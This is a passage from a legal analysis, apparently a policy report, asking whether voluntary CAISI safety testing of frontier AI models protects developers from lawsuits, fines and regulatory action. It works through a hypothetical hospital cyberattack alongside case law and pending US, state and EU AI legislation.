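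Congress has made exceptions to this. For example, a statute lets a bank show privileged documents to its federal supervisor without losing the privilege against others. Developers have no general provision like that for CAISI, so the practical advice is to give the evaluators the model and the technical facts, which were never privileged, but withhold the lawyers' memos.

### Knowledge as evidence

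With the report, the hospital can try to show negligence without having experts testify that a careful developer would have discovered the weakness. Its lawyer can go straight to asking what the developer did in the weeks before release.

The rules of evidence probably won't keep the report out of court. The ban on hearsay has an exception for factual findings from a legally authorised government investigation, and this arguably covers a CAISI evaluation. The hospital may not need the exception, since it can offer the report only to show what the developer had read.

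The law does not shield the April improvements either. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars a plaintiff from proving negligence with safety measures the defendant took after the injury, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. The developer strengthened its safeguards two months before the attack, so the rule does not apply, and the hospital can present the improvements as evidence that the developer understood the danger. The rule would cover any further improvements made in July.

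Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California, one way for a plaintiff to win them is to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and the company sold the car without making inexpensive safety changes. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount.

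The developer in the hospital case is in a much stronger position than Ford was. It is hard to prove conscious disregard against a company that invited the government to look for dangers and then worked on the one it found. The developer could show the jury both the report and the fix, but the hospital could insist that the jury see the whole report, not just the favorable pages. If the engineers had recommended a stronger safeguard and a manager had rejected it to avoid delaying the launch, the jury would probably hear about that too.

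How much the test hurts the developer in court therefore depends on what its staff already knew. If they had found the weakness in February, CAISI's report adds independent evidence of it, but the developer learns nothing new. The developer's legal exposure grows most when CAISI finds something the developer missed, which is also when the test does the most good.

### What a listed developer owes its investors

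When Protect Democracy filed its complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November. A listed developer has to consider whether investors are entitled to know about a bad test result. Investors might well care about a finding that made officials more likely to issue another directive like the one in June, which suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's most advanced models within 90 minutes.

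American securities law does not require companies to reveal everything important as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates SEC Rule 10b-5(b), the main provision against misleading statements, only if it makes something the company said misleading. The law is stricter for the registration statement that a company files before selling new shares. Investors can also sue if that document omits facts that the securities rules required it to include, such as the main risks of the investment.

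The closest precedent on official feedback is *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), from the federal appeals court in New York. The FDA had repeatedly raised concerns with Sanofi, and with a company Sanofi later bought, about their trials of a multiple sclerosis drug, because either the patients or the researchers knew who was getting which treatment. Sanofi expressed optimism about approval and did not mention these concerns. When the FDA published them in 2013, securities whose payout depended partly on the drug's approval lost more than half their value. The agency then declined to approve the drug, but approved it the next year.

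The judges ruled against the investors, holding that an honest opinion does not become misleading merely because the company knows a fact that weighs against it. They reasoned that sophisticated investors would expect a drug company to be in continual discussion with the FDA, and the agency's preference for a different kind of trial was already public. A developer could make a similar argument about interim feedback from CAISI, especially if the developer had said only that it was confident in its model's safety.

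But investors know much less about CAISI's testing than about drug approval. The FDA's standards are largely public, and it now publishes its rejection letters, while the benchmark for covered frontier models is classified and the framework is secret. Investors can't allow for officials' warnings if they don't know officials give them. A court might therefore be less willing than the judges in *Sanofi* to assume that people buying a developer's shares knew it might have received warnings it didn't disclose.

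The wording of a developer's risk disclosures matters too. In 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, the appeals court for the western states held that investors could sue over a warning that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. An AI company's warning that criminals "could" misuse its models would not quite fit that description after the March test, because no criminal had attacked anything yet. Investors would have a much stronger argument if a developer told them the government had tested its model but left out that the model had broken into the servers.

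## Can a developer rely in court on having been tested

Suppose the March test in the hospital case goes well for the developer instead of badly. CAISI tests the model for a few weeks and writes to the developer that it found no serious concern. The developer releases the model in April, and in June a criminal uses it to shut down the hospital with a technique the evaluators had not tried. In July a federal agency orders the developer to restrict the model and fines the company for having sold it since April. In the autumn, California and a patient whose operation the attack interrupted both sue the developer under state law.

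The developer will want to show CAISI's letter to all three opponents. The developer has more legal arguments against the federal agency than against the other two, but most of them are weak.

### Estoppel against the government

Estoppel stops a party from going back on a statement on which another reasonably relied. In a dispute between two companies, the one claiming estoppel must show that the other misled it, that it reasonably relied on the statement, and that it was left worse off as a result. Proving all of this has never been enough in the Supreme Court when the other party is the federal government. The Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, an archived page of its manual for civil cases, stated that no decision of the Court had allowed estoppel against the government in any circumstance.

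The modern cases begin with *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In 1945, Idaho wheat farmers told the local agents of a federal crop insurer that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres, and the agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it. The insurer refused to pay because a regulation published in the Federal Register some weeks before the farmers applied had excluded reseeded wheat. Justice Frankfurter, writing for a 5–4 majority, accepted that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent doesn't know it. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who kept up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops". AI developers can expect less sympathy because they employ people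 to read the Federal Register.

In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit. He also ignored his agency's manual, which instructed him to recommend that she apply in writing anyway. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force and that she could not recover the payments she had missed. By the same reasoning, a developer would gain little by showing that CAISI's evaluators had departed from their own testing protocol.

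The facts of *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) are closer to AI testing. A non-profit home-nursing service asked Travelers, the insurer that handled its Medicare payments for the government, whether it could claim for salaries that another federal grant already covered. A Travelers manager told it more than once, always orally, that it could. The service relied on this advice to expand, and the government later demanded $71,480 back. The Supreme Court ruled for the government. The service knew that Travelers was only a conduit and could not settle questions of policy. The justices also thought the service should not have relied on oral advice, because writing advice down makes its author reflect and lets others check it. Finally, the service was losing only money that it should never have received.

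CAISI is in much the same position as Travelers, because it does not decide what other agencies enforce. Its letter at least puts the advice in writing. The developer would still have to prove that it acted differently because of the letter. If the developer had fixed its launch date before the test began and would have released the model anyway, it did not rely on CAISI.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with failing eyesight, brought the most recent of these four cases. He asked the Navy's personnel office how much he could earn from driving a school bus without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an out-of-date form, he worked too much overtime, and he lost $3,993. An appeals court thought this was one of the rare cases where estoppel should apply. A majority of the Supreme Court disagreed in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), because the Constitution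 allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised. The majority added that the Court had "reversed every finding of estoppel" it had ever reviewed. An administrative board had earlier rejected Richmond's claim partly because his advice came from the Navy and not from the agency that ran the pensions, which is a bad sign for a developer that relied on CAISI.

The developer has a respectable reply. It isn't asking for money from the Treasury, so the constitutional ground in *Richmond* does not apply. It also has a written assessment that experts spent weeks producing. The justices have repeatedly declined to rule out estoppel altogether. In *Heckler* they spoke of citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government, and in a footnote to *Hansen* they distinguished earlier cases in which the government had signed written agreements.

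CAISI's letter accurately reported that its evaluators had found no serious concern, which weakens the developer's estoppel claim. Lower courts that leave room for estoppel generally require "affirmative misconduct" by an official, which means something worse than a mistake, and CAISI may not have made even a mistake. Nor did it promise anything about what another agency would do in July. The justices in *Richmond* also worried that if officials' errors bound the government, agencies might cut back the free advice they give the public, and CAISI would have the same reason to say less in its letters.

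### Punishment without fair notice

Defendants have done better when the government tried to punish them for breaking a rule whose meaning it had left unclear. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors had charged a company under an 1899 law that banned dumping refuse in navigable waters, because it had discharged industrial waste into a river. For years the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had published regulations that applied the ban only to waste that got in the way of ships. The Supreme Court agreed with the prosecutors that the ban was wider, but held that the company should have had the chance to prove that the Corps had "affirmatively misled" it. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the company had relied on the regulations and whether that was reasonable.

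The same idea applies to civil fines. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had fined General Electric $25,000 for how it processed polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The federal appeals court in Washington found the agency's reading of its regulations permissible but set aside the fine, because the regulations had not given the company fair warning of that reading. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. The court also counted it against the EPA that its own offices had disagreed about what the rules meant.

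If the July fine rests on a rule that nobody could have read as covering the April release, the developer has a good chance of avoiding it. CAISI's letter adds only limited support to that argument, because it addresses what the model can do, while fair notice depends on whether the developer could have known what the law required. The chemical company and General Electric could both point to published material from the agency pursuing them, whereas the developer has a private letter from a different office.

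A letter from the NSA saying that a model was not a covered frontier model would be more useful to its developer in court than having been tested. If another agency later fined the developer for failing to treat the model as one, the developer could rely on a ruling by the agency that decides the question under the June 2026 order. The order currently attaches no penalty to a model's status, so developers don't yet need this defence. If Congress added penalties, the classified threshold would become a problem for the government, since a developer can hardly identify a standard with certainty if it isn't allowed to read it.

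Even if the developer won completely on fair notice, the court would cancel only the fine. General Electric had to follow the EPA's interpretation from then on, and the developer would still have to obey the order restricting its model.

### When an agency changes its mind

The developer could challenge the restriction itself by arguing that the government changed its position without a proper explanation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and litigants often challenge sudden reversals on that ground.

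The leading case on changes in agency policy is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated expletives on television. In 2004 it announced that it no longer would, and it later found that Fox had broken the rules in two earlier broadcasts of a music awards show. The Supreme Court upheld the change of policy 5–4. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and must have good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or upsets serious reliance interests, meaning plans that people reasonably built on the old policy. The dispute returned to the Court in 2012, and Fox won because the FCC had not given broadcasters fair notice of the stricter policy before the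 programmes aired. The Court left the FCC free to keep the policy for later broadcasts.

*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) is the developer's best authority. The Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children. The Supreme Court set that decision aside 5–4, partly because the department had not considered how those people had arranged their lives around the programme. The government objected that the memorandum creating the programme expressly disclaimed conferring any rights. Chief Justice Roberts answered that such disclaimers affect how strong a reliance interest is but do not automatically defeat it. This matters to a developer because its agreement with CAISI probably contains many similar disclaimers.

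Five years later the Court was less generous to a group of e-cigarette companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put off enforcing the law against e-cigarettes for two to three years so that manufacturers could apply for authorisation, and had published guidance on what to send. In 2021 it turned down more than a million applications for flavoured products. Some manufacturers persuaded an appeals court that the agency had judged them by different standards from those in its guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The justices compared the guidance with the denials and found them consistent enough. They also found that the FDA had not created a "safe harbor" for other devices by telling companies it would pursue one type first.

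Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), a law firm's note, highlights Justice Alito's statement that a company's belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". This greatly weakens the argument for an implied safe harbor, which consists of exactly such a belief.

The justices left one of the manufacturers' arguments open. The FDA had told the manufacturers that their marketing plans would be "critical" to their applications, but then didn't look at the plans, to save time. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether this error was harmless. According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, another law firm's account, they also agreed that an agency "should not mislead regulated entities". An assurance about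 procedure may therefore protect a developer more than a hint about the outcome. If the agency had promised to consider CAISI's results before restricting any model, and then restricted one without looking at them, the developer would have a legitimate complaint.

Without such a promise, the developer must first show that an agency changed its position. The agency that acted in July had never expressed a view on the model. If it was the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the developer could argue that the department, which also houses CAISI, had contradicted itself. The department could reply that a hospital had since shut down, which is a strong reason to reconsider. If the president ordered the restriction, the developer could not make this argument at all, because the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions.

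A developer that won would normally get a new decision from the agency, which could impose the same restriction again with better reasons. Delay still has some value in this industry, because if a judge suspended the restriction for six months while the agency rewrote its explanation, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

### Preemption and the need for a binding requirement

California and the patient never told the developer anything, so the developer cannot hold them to CAISI's letter. To stop their lawsuits, it would need preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law, including lawsuits brought under state law.

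California might sue under SB 53, its 2025 law on the largest AI developers. LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* explains that a developer must keep the commitments in its published safety framework until it amends the framework, and that the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer had promised to test every model against a certain kind of attack but skipped the test because CAISI's results looked fine. The developer could use CAISI's letter to explain why it skipped the test, but the letter would not excuse the omission. The patient would more likely sue for negligence or for selling a defective product.

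Three Supreme Court cases on medical products show what preemption requires. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery when a wire in her pacemaker failed. The FDA had allowed the device onto the market after checking only that it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This kind of review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full approval. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones. But the Court held that the woman could sue over the design, because the FDA had never required that design or judged it safe.

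In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter that the FDA had fully approved burst in a man's artery during surgery. The FDA had examined the device's safety and effectiveness in detail, and after approval the manufacturer could make almost no changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Court ruled 8–1 that this approval imposed federal requirements specific to the device, and that a state jury could not demand a different design or label.

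The FDA had also approved the drug label in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), but the patient won. Diana Levine, a musician, lost much of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. No statute expressly preempted suits over prescription drugs, so Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and a Vermont jury. The Court disagreed 6–3, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused the change.

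The manufacturer in *Riegel* won because federal law required it to keep to the approved design. A developer whose model CAISI has tested can change the model immediately afterwards, or add safeguards that CAISI never suggested. The developer is in a weaker position than Wyeth, which had an approved label, or the manufacturer in *Lohr*, which needed the FDA's clearance to sell its pacemaker.

The developer might argue instead that the government looked at the danger and decided no restriction was necessary. A boat-engine manufacturer made this argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), after a propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and chosen not to require them. All nine justices held that this choice did not prevent a state suit over the missing guard, because a federal decision not to regulate does not by itself bar states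 from doing so.

A more ambitious version relies on *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag. The Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags were phased in, and the suit would have taken that choice away. The developer could argue that the federal government likewise deliberately kept AI review voluntary, and that state lawsuits over reviewed models would frustrate that decision. But the department in *Geier* had written its choice into a binding safety standard, as a statute authorised it to do. The June order creates no standard for releasing a model. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) stresses that section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, which makes a conflict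 with state law very hard to find.

### What a good result is worth to a jury

Without preemption, the patient's case goes ahead under state tort law. A defendant that complied with a government safety standard can offer its compliance as evidence that it took care, but in most states the jury may still find it liable. Courts usually treat such standards as minimums because a regulator writes a rule for a whole industry, often years before the accident, and a particular defendant may have known of a danger the regulator had not considered.

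The Oklahoma Supreme Court applied the rule in *Edwards v. Basel Pharmaceuticals* (1997), where a man died after smoking while wearing two nicotine patches. The manufacturer had given patients the warning that the FDA required, but the court held that this did not necessarily satisfy its duty under state law. Courts occasionally side with a manufacturer that did what regulators required. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who could read only Spanish gave her child aspirin with warnings in English, and the child developed a severe illness linked to the drug. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to print the warnings in Spanish. Legislators and the FDA had considered foreign-language labels and required only English, and the court thought they were better placed to decide the question.

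*Ramirez* would help a developer most if CAISI had considered the weakness that the criminal exploited and had set a rule for handling it. But a voluntary test probably doesn't set any standard. CAISI hasn't announced a score that makes a release acceptable, so a test result gives a developer nothing to comply with. The NSA's threshold only determines which models the government wants to review, and a model below it might still be dangerous enough to shut down a hospital.

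Testing could matter more as an industry custom. Juries often hear what careful companies in the same business do, and if the leading developers all submit their models, a company that refuses will look careless. Arnold & Porter expect something similar from regulators, who may turn voluntary standards into benchmarks for later rules or government purchasing. A developer that took part can show that it did what its competitors did, but a jury may still decide that the whole industry was careless. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owners liable.

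CAISI's letter would help the developer most in a dispute over what it knew. The patient would find it hard to argue that a company knowingly released a dangerous model when it had asked government experts to look for dangers and received a reassuring answer, and even harder to prove the conscious disregard for safety that California requires for punitive damages. The letter would help less against a claim that the product was defective, since such claims can succeed even against a careful manufacturer.

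The patient's lawyer would then ask what the evaluators had tested. If the criminal had used a technique that CAISI's tasks didn't cover, the developer could use the letter only as evidence of general diligence. If a chatbot had instead given someone disastrous medical advice, the letter would be nearly irrelevant.

Before CAISI signed its first testing agreements, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) as part of a report on AI accountability. It says that audits and evaluations can help injured people understand what caused the harm and decide whether to sue, and that developers could also benefit from better information about which processes are defensible. It also passes on a warning from The Future Society, a non-profit, about "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit mainly to escape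 liability. A jury that suspected this might give the developer's letter very little weight.

### What an agency would have to write

The developer needs a different letter for its reliance to hold up in court against the federal government. The head of the agency that could bring the case, or someone with properly delegated authority, would have to sign it. The letter would identify the version of the model that the developer will release and the safeguards it will have, since the evaluators may have tested neither. It would also name the law in question and state how the agency interprets it.

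The letter would also need to make an actual commitment. For example, the agency could promise not to seek penalties for anything the developer does in line with the letter until the agency withdraws it in writing, and could list the grounds for withdrawal, such as new evidence of danger or false information from the developer. If the agency published the letter, with sensitive details removed, the developer could cite it as a public statement of what the law required. The developer should keep a record of what it did because of the letter, such as launching in April instead of spending another two months on safeguards.

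A court would probably not let the agency fine the developer for conduct that such a letter had approved. If the agency later changed its reading of the law, it would be changing its own position, so it would have to explain why and consider the developer's reliance. It could still restrict the model after the attack on the hospital, and no sensible agency would agree to give up that power.

The June order doesn't prevent officials from writing letters like this. Arnold & Porter point out that because the order doesn't address companies that stay out, agencies have room to create incentives for those that join. But the government already gets access to the leading developers' models without promising anything in return, so it has little reason to start writing such letters.

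Even a perfect letter would not be a defence against California or the patient. To give developers one, Congress would have to pass a law that set binding conditions for releasing a model and barred states from imposing different ones, as it did for medical devices. To get the protection that the catheter manufacturer had in *Riegel*, developers would have to accept something very like the licensing system that section 3(c) rules out.

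## Laws and bills that grant protection outright

No American law in force in December 2026 appears to protect a developer because CAISI tested its model. An Illinois bill promoted by OpenAI came closest to offering that protection, but it stalled in May. Congress has, however, passed laws that protect makers of anti-terrorism technology and companies that share information about cyberattacks.

### Protection for sharing information

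The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily give the government, or each other, "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2024) defines these indicators to include information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control". If the developer in the hospital case wrote to officials in March to explain how its model had broken into the servers, the explanation would probably qualify, but a benchmark score showing only that the model was good at hacking probably would not.

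*Protection from liability* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act sets out. The hospital, however, would be suing over the April release of the model, and the Act gives the developer no defence to that.

The Act's limit on government use is more useful to a developer. It expressly bars federal, state and local agencies from using an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Officials must also withhold the indicator from FOIA requesters, and the company does not waive any privilege by sharing it with the government.

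The U.S. Code also lists exceptions to the Act's protections. Officials may use indicators to prosecute computer crime, so a developer whose own AI agents had broken into someone's network could not rely on the Act. Regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may use indicators when they write or apply rules for information systems. The Act covers what a company provides to the government, so it probably doesn't cover a weakness that CAISI's own staff discovered.

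A developer could also lose protection from lawsuits by sending indicators to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department. To keep that protection, a company that sends indicators to the government by email, web form or automated feed generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The limit on regulatory use should still apply to indicators emailed to CAISI.

This law has lapsed twice. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill ending that autumn's government shutdown revived it until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it on February 3, this time retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, as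 DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, whose committee handles the law and who wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. A developer relying on the Act, or on the federal clearinghouse for software flaws that depends on it, may therefore have to check whether the Act was in force at the time.

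Two House proposals from June 2026 would apply similar ideas to AI. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Moran, would make developers of certain powerful models report dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the Commerce Secretary within seven days. Reportable capabilities include those that could materially help attacks on critical infrastructure, so the developer in the hospital case would probably have to report the March finding. In return, nobody could obtain the report in discovery or use it as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case. No government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. These limits would still apply if the Secretary shared the report with the police.

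The bill, which has not become law, has three exceptions. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, which would seem to allow another order suspending a model. They could also use the report to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million per day of violation. And the developer would remain liable for anything its opponents could prove with independently obtained information, such as its engineers' earlier emails about the weakness. The bill does not mention evaluations by CAISI, so the center's own file would be protected only where it repeated what the developer had reported.

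The other proposal, Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about serious AI risks or agree to delay a release because of one. They would have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission before coordinating a delay. The companies would also have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for safety. The exemption for sharing information would not cover price-fixing. Congress does not appear to have enacted the amendment. It would help a developer that warned its competitors about the hospital servers, but only against a claim that the companies had colluded.

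### Protection after a government review

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to what a developer might want from CAISI, because a company earns protection by submitting its product to the government. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks, when manufacturers worried that a single failure of their security equipment could bankrupt them. The criteria in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) include whether the technology works and whether its maker would keep it off the market without protection. If the Secretary of Homeland Security designates a technology, the seller must buy a set amount of liability insurance, which caps the seller's total liability for a terrorist attack. Victims must sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. A designation typically lasts five years, according to DHS's *Benefits To Your Company*.

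A seller can get more protection by going through a second, deeper review. The seller gives the department its own safety and hazard analyses, and officials decide whether the design will perform as intended and is safe for that use. If they approve it, the seller receives a certificate and can invoke the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that build things to the government's specifications. Victims can defeat this defence only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct, rather than an honest mistake, in what the seller told the department. The seller therefore has a strong reason to be candid with the reviewers.

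A general-purpose AI model would be unlikely to qualify. The Act covers technology that someone designed, modified or bought for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting the harm from it. A version of the model adapted to detect attacks on hospital networks might qualify, but the version the criminal used would not. The Secretary also has to determine that the attack was an act of terrorism. That question arose after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas festival in 2017. MGM Resorts, whose security contractor held a certificate, sued more than 1,000 victims and relatives, asking courts to declare that the Act protected it. MGM settled for up to $800 million after a public outcry, and no court ruled on the argument.

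The EU's AI Act offers narrower protection through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops an AI system under a regulator's supervision. Under Article 57, authorities cannot fine a participant for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. If authorities responsible for other laws actively took part in the supervision, they cannot fine it under those laws either. The participant stays liable for any damage its experiments cause to others. The EU could offer this protection because the officials who supervise the sandbox belong to the system that would impose the fines, whereas CAISI does not impose fines.

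In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which has not become law, would let developers apply to have federal regulations waived or modified. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI ‘sandbox’ bill creating safe harbor* that the White House science office would coordinate agencies' decisions on the applications. A waiver could protect a developer well against the agency that wrote the rule, but not against a lawsuit from, for example, a patient.

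### Credit for testing and for commitments

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems built with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A company is not liable under the Act if it discovers the violation through feedback from another person or through testing, including attempts to make its own system misbehave. A developer that learned of the problem from CAISI could therefore probably use this defence. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and the defence applies only to that enforcement, so it would not protect a developer from the hospital's negligence claim. A developer that had no harmful intention would rarely need the defence.

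In the EU, providers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice and rely on it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements until formal standards exist. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. In many cases, the code asks signatories to have outside experts evaluate their riskiest models, so a test by a government institute could help a developer show that it had kept this commitment. That could reduce a fine or make compliance easier to prove, but the hospital could still sue.

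None of the three main American state laws on advanced AI seems to give developers credit for federal testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators, so a developer can mention CAISI, but the law gives it no protection for doing so. The law also lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. Summaries of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, describe safety frameworks and incident reports but mention no benefit for developers that CAISI has tested.

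Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers added a clause to make clear that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue. The clause protects developers from private suits under the audit law, but it should not affect suits that a hospital or patient could bring under ordinary tort law.

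### The Illinois bill that would have rewarded an agreement with CAISI

Illinois legislators considered a much more generous bill in the same session, SB 3444, which Cutinello described as an initiative of OpenAI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as SB 3444 is titled, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage.

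A developer with a suitable safety protocol could also satisfy the publication requirements by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models, help it evaluate them for dangers in areas such as hacking and biology, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market. CAISI's agreements probably meet most of these conditions. Instead of making such an agreement, the developer could agree to follow the EU's code of practice.

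A developer would qualify for protection by signing an agreement that met the bill's conditions and certifying to the state attorney general that it had done so. A materially false certification would violate the Act. The bill doesn't require the agency to test the model that caused the harm, or the developer to fix what the agency finds. A developer that gave CAISI full access to a model would get the same protection as one that gave it a heavily restricted version, if both agreements met the conditions.

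Even this bill would probably not protect the developer in the hospital case. The attack would not be a critical harm if fewer than 100 people were seriously hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. Unless a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is involved, the bill also covers only crimes that the model commits with "no meaningful human intervention", and a criminal directed this attack. Oddly, victims could sue a merely careless developer over ten deaths, but not over a hundred if the disaster met the bill's definition of critical harm.

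Supporters of such laws usually argue that companies share more when they have less to fear. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes cybersecurity practitioners who make this argument about the 2015 Act. One of them, Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, contrasts America's voluntary approach with the EU's compulsory reporting and says the voluntary approach needs "a long-term, predictable structure to build trust". Supporters of SB 3444 could add that a developer facing unlimited liability for a catastrophe might hesitate to let officials study its most dangerous models.

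Critics thought the Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers too much protection for what it required of them. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic opposed it. The argument that protection encourages candour is weaker for this bill than for the 2015 Act, which ties its protection to the information a company hands over. SB 3444 would reward a developer for signing, so a developer that had signed would gain nothing more from the bill by being frank. A stricter version could require the developer to submit the model it planned to release and disclose its own test results.

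The bill has not passed. The Illinois Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

### Certificates from private panels

Other proposals would have private organisations do the testing. Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would have approved panels of independent experts to certify AI models. In its early form, the bill gave a developer with a current certificate a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. It does not appear to have become law, but supporters have promoted the idea elsewhere under the name "independent verification organisations". The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, released in the House of Representatives in June, has separate sections on CAISI and on audits by these organisations.

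Supporters argue that specialist panels could update their standards faster than a legislature and would know more about AI than a jury. But developers might choose the most lenient panel, and a panel that depended on their fees could attract them by making its certificates easy to get. Each certificate would limit what an injured person could recover. SB 813 tried to discourage leniency by letting the attorney general withdraw a panel's approval. A government tester like CAISI does not compete for customers, but it depends on developers' goodwill for access.

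Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation and the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and keep both up to date, but it would not need any outside test. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. Lummis argues that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can take responsibility for using it. That argument doesn't apply when the user is a criminal. Congress has not passed the bill.

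No federal bill proposed in 2026 appears to offer immunity from lawsuits or protection from state law specifically in return for CAISI testing.

### Whether the demand for these laws shows that cooperation does not protect

OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the federal government when it promoted SB 3444. It had sought similar protection in California in August 2025, when it wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month without that provision. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask two states for this protection if testing agreements already provided it.

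One reply is that companies often want a law to confirm what officials already do. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies did it properly, but Congress still wrote an antitrust exemption into the 2015 Act. The Act also preserves any defences companies already had, which suggests that Congress did not assume they had none.

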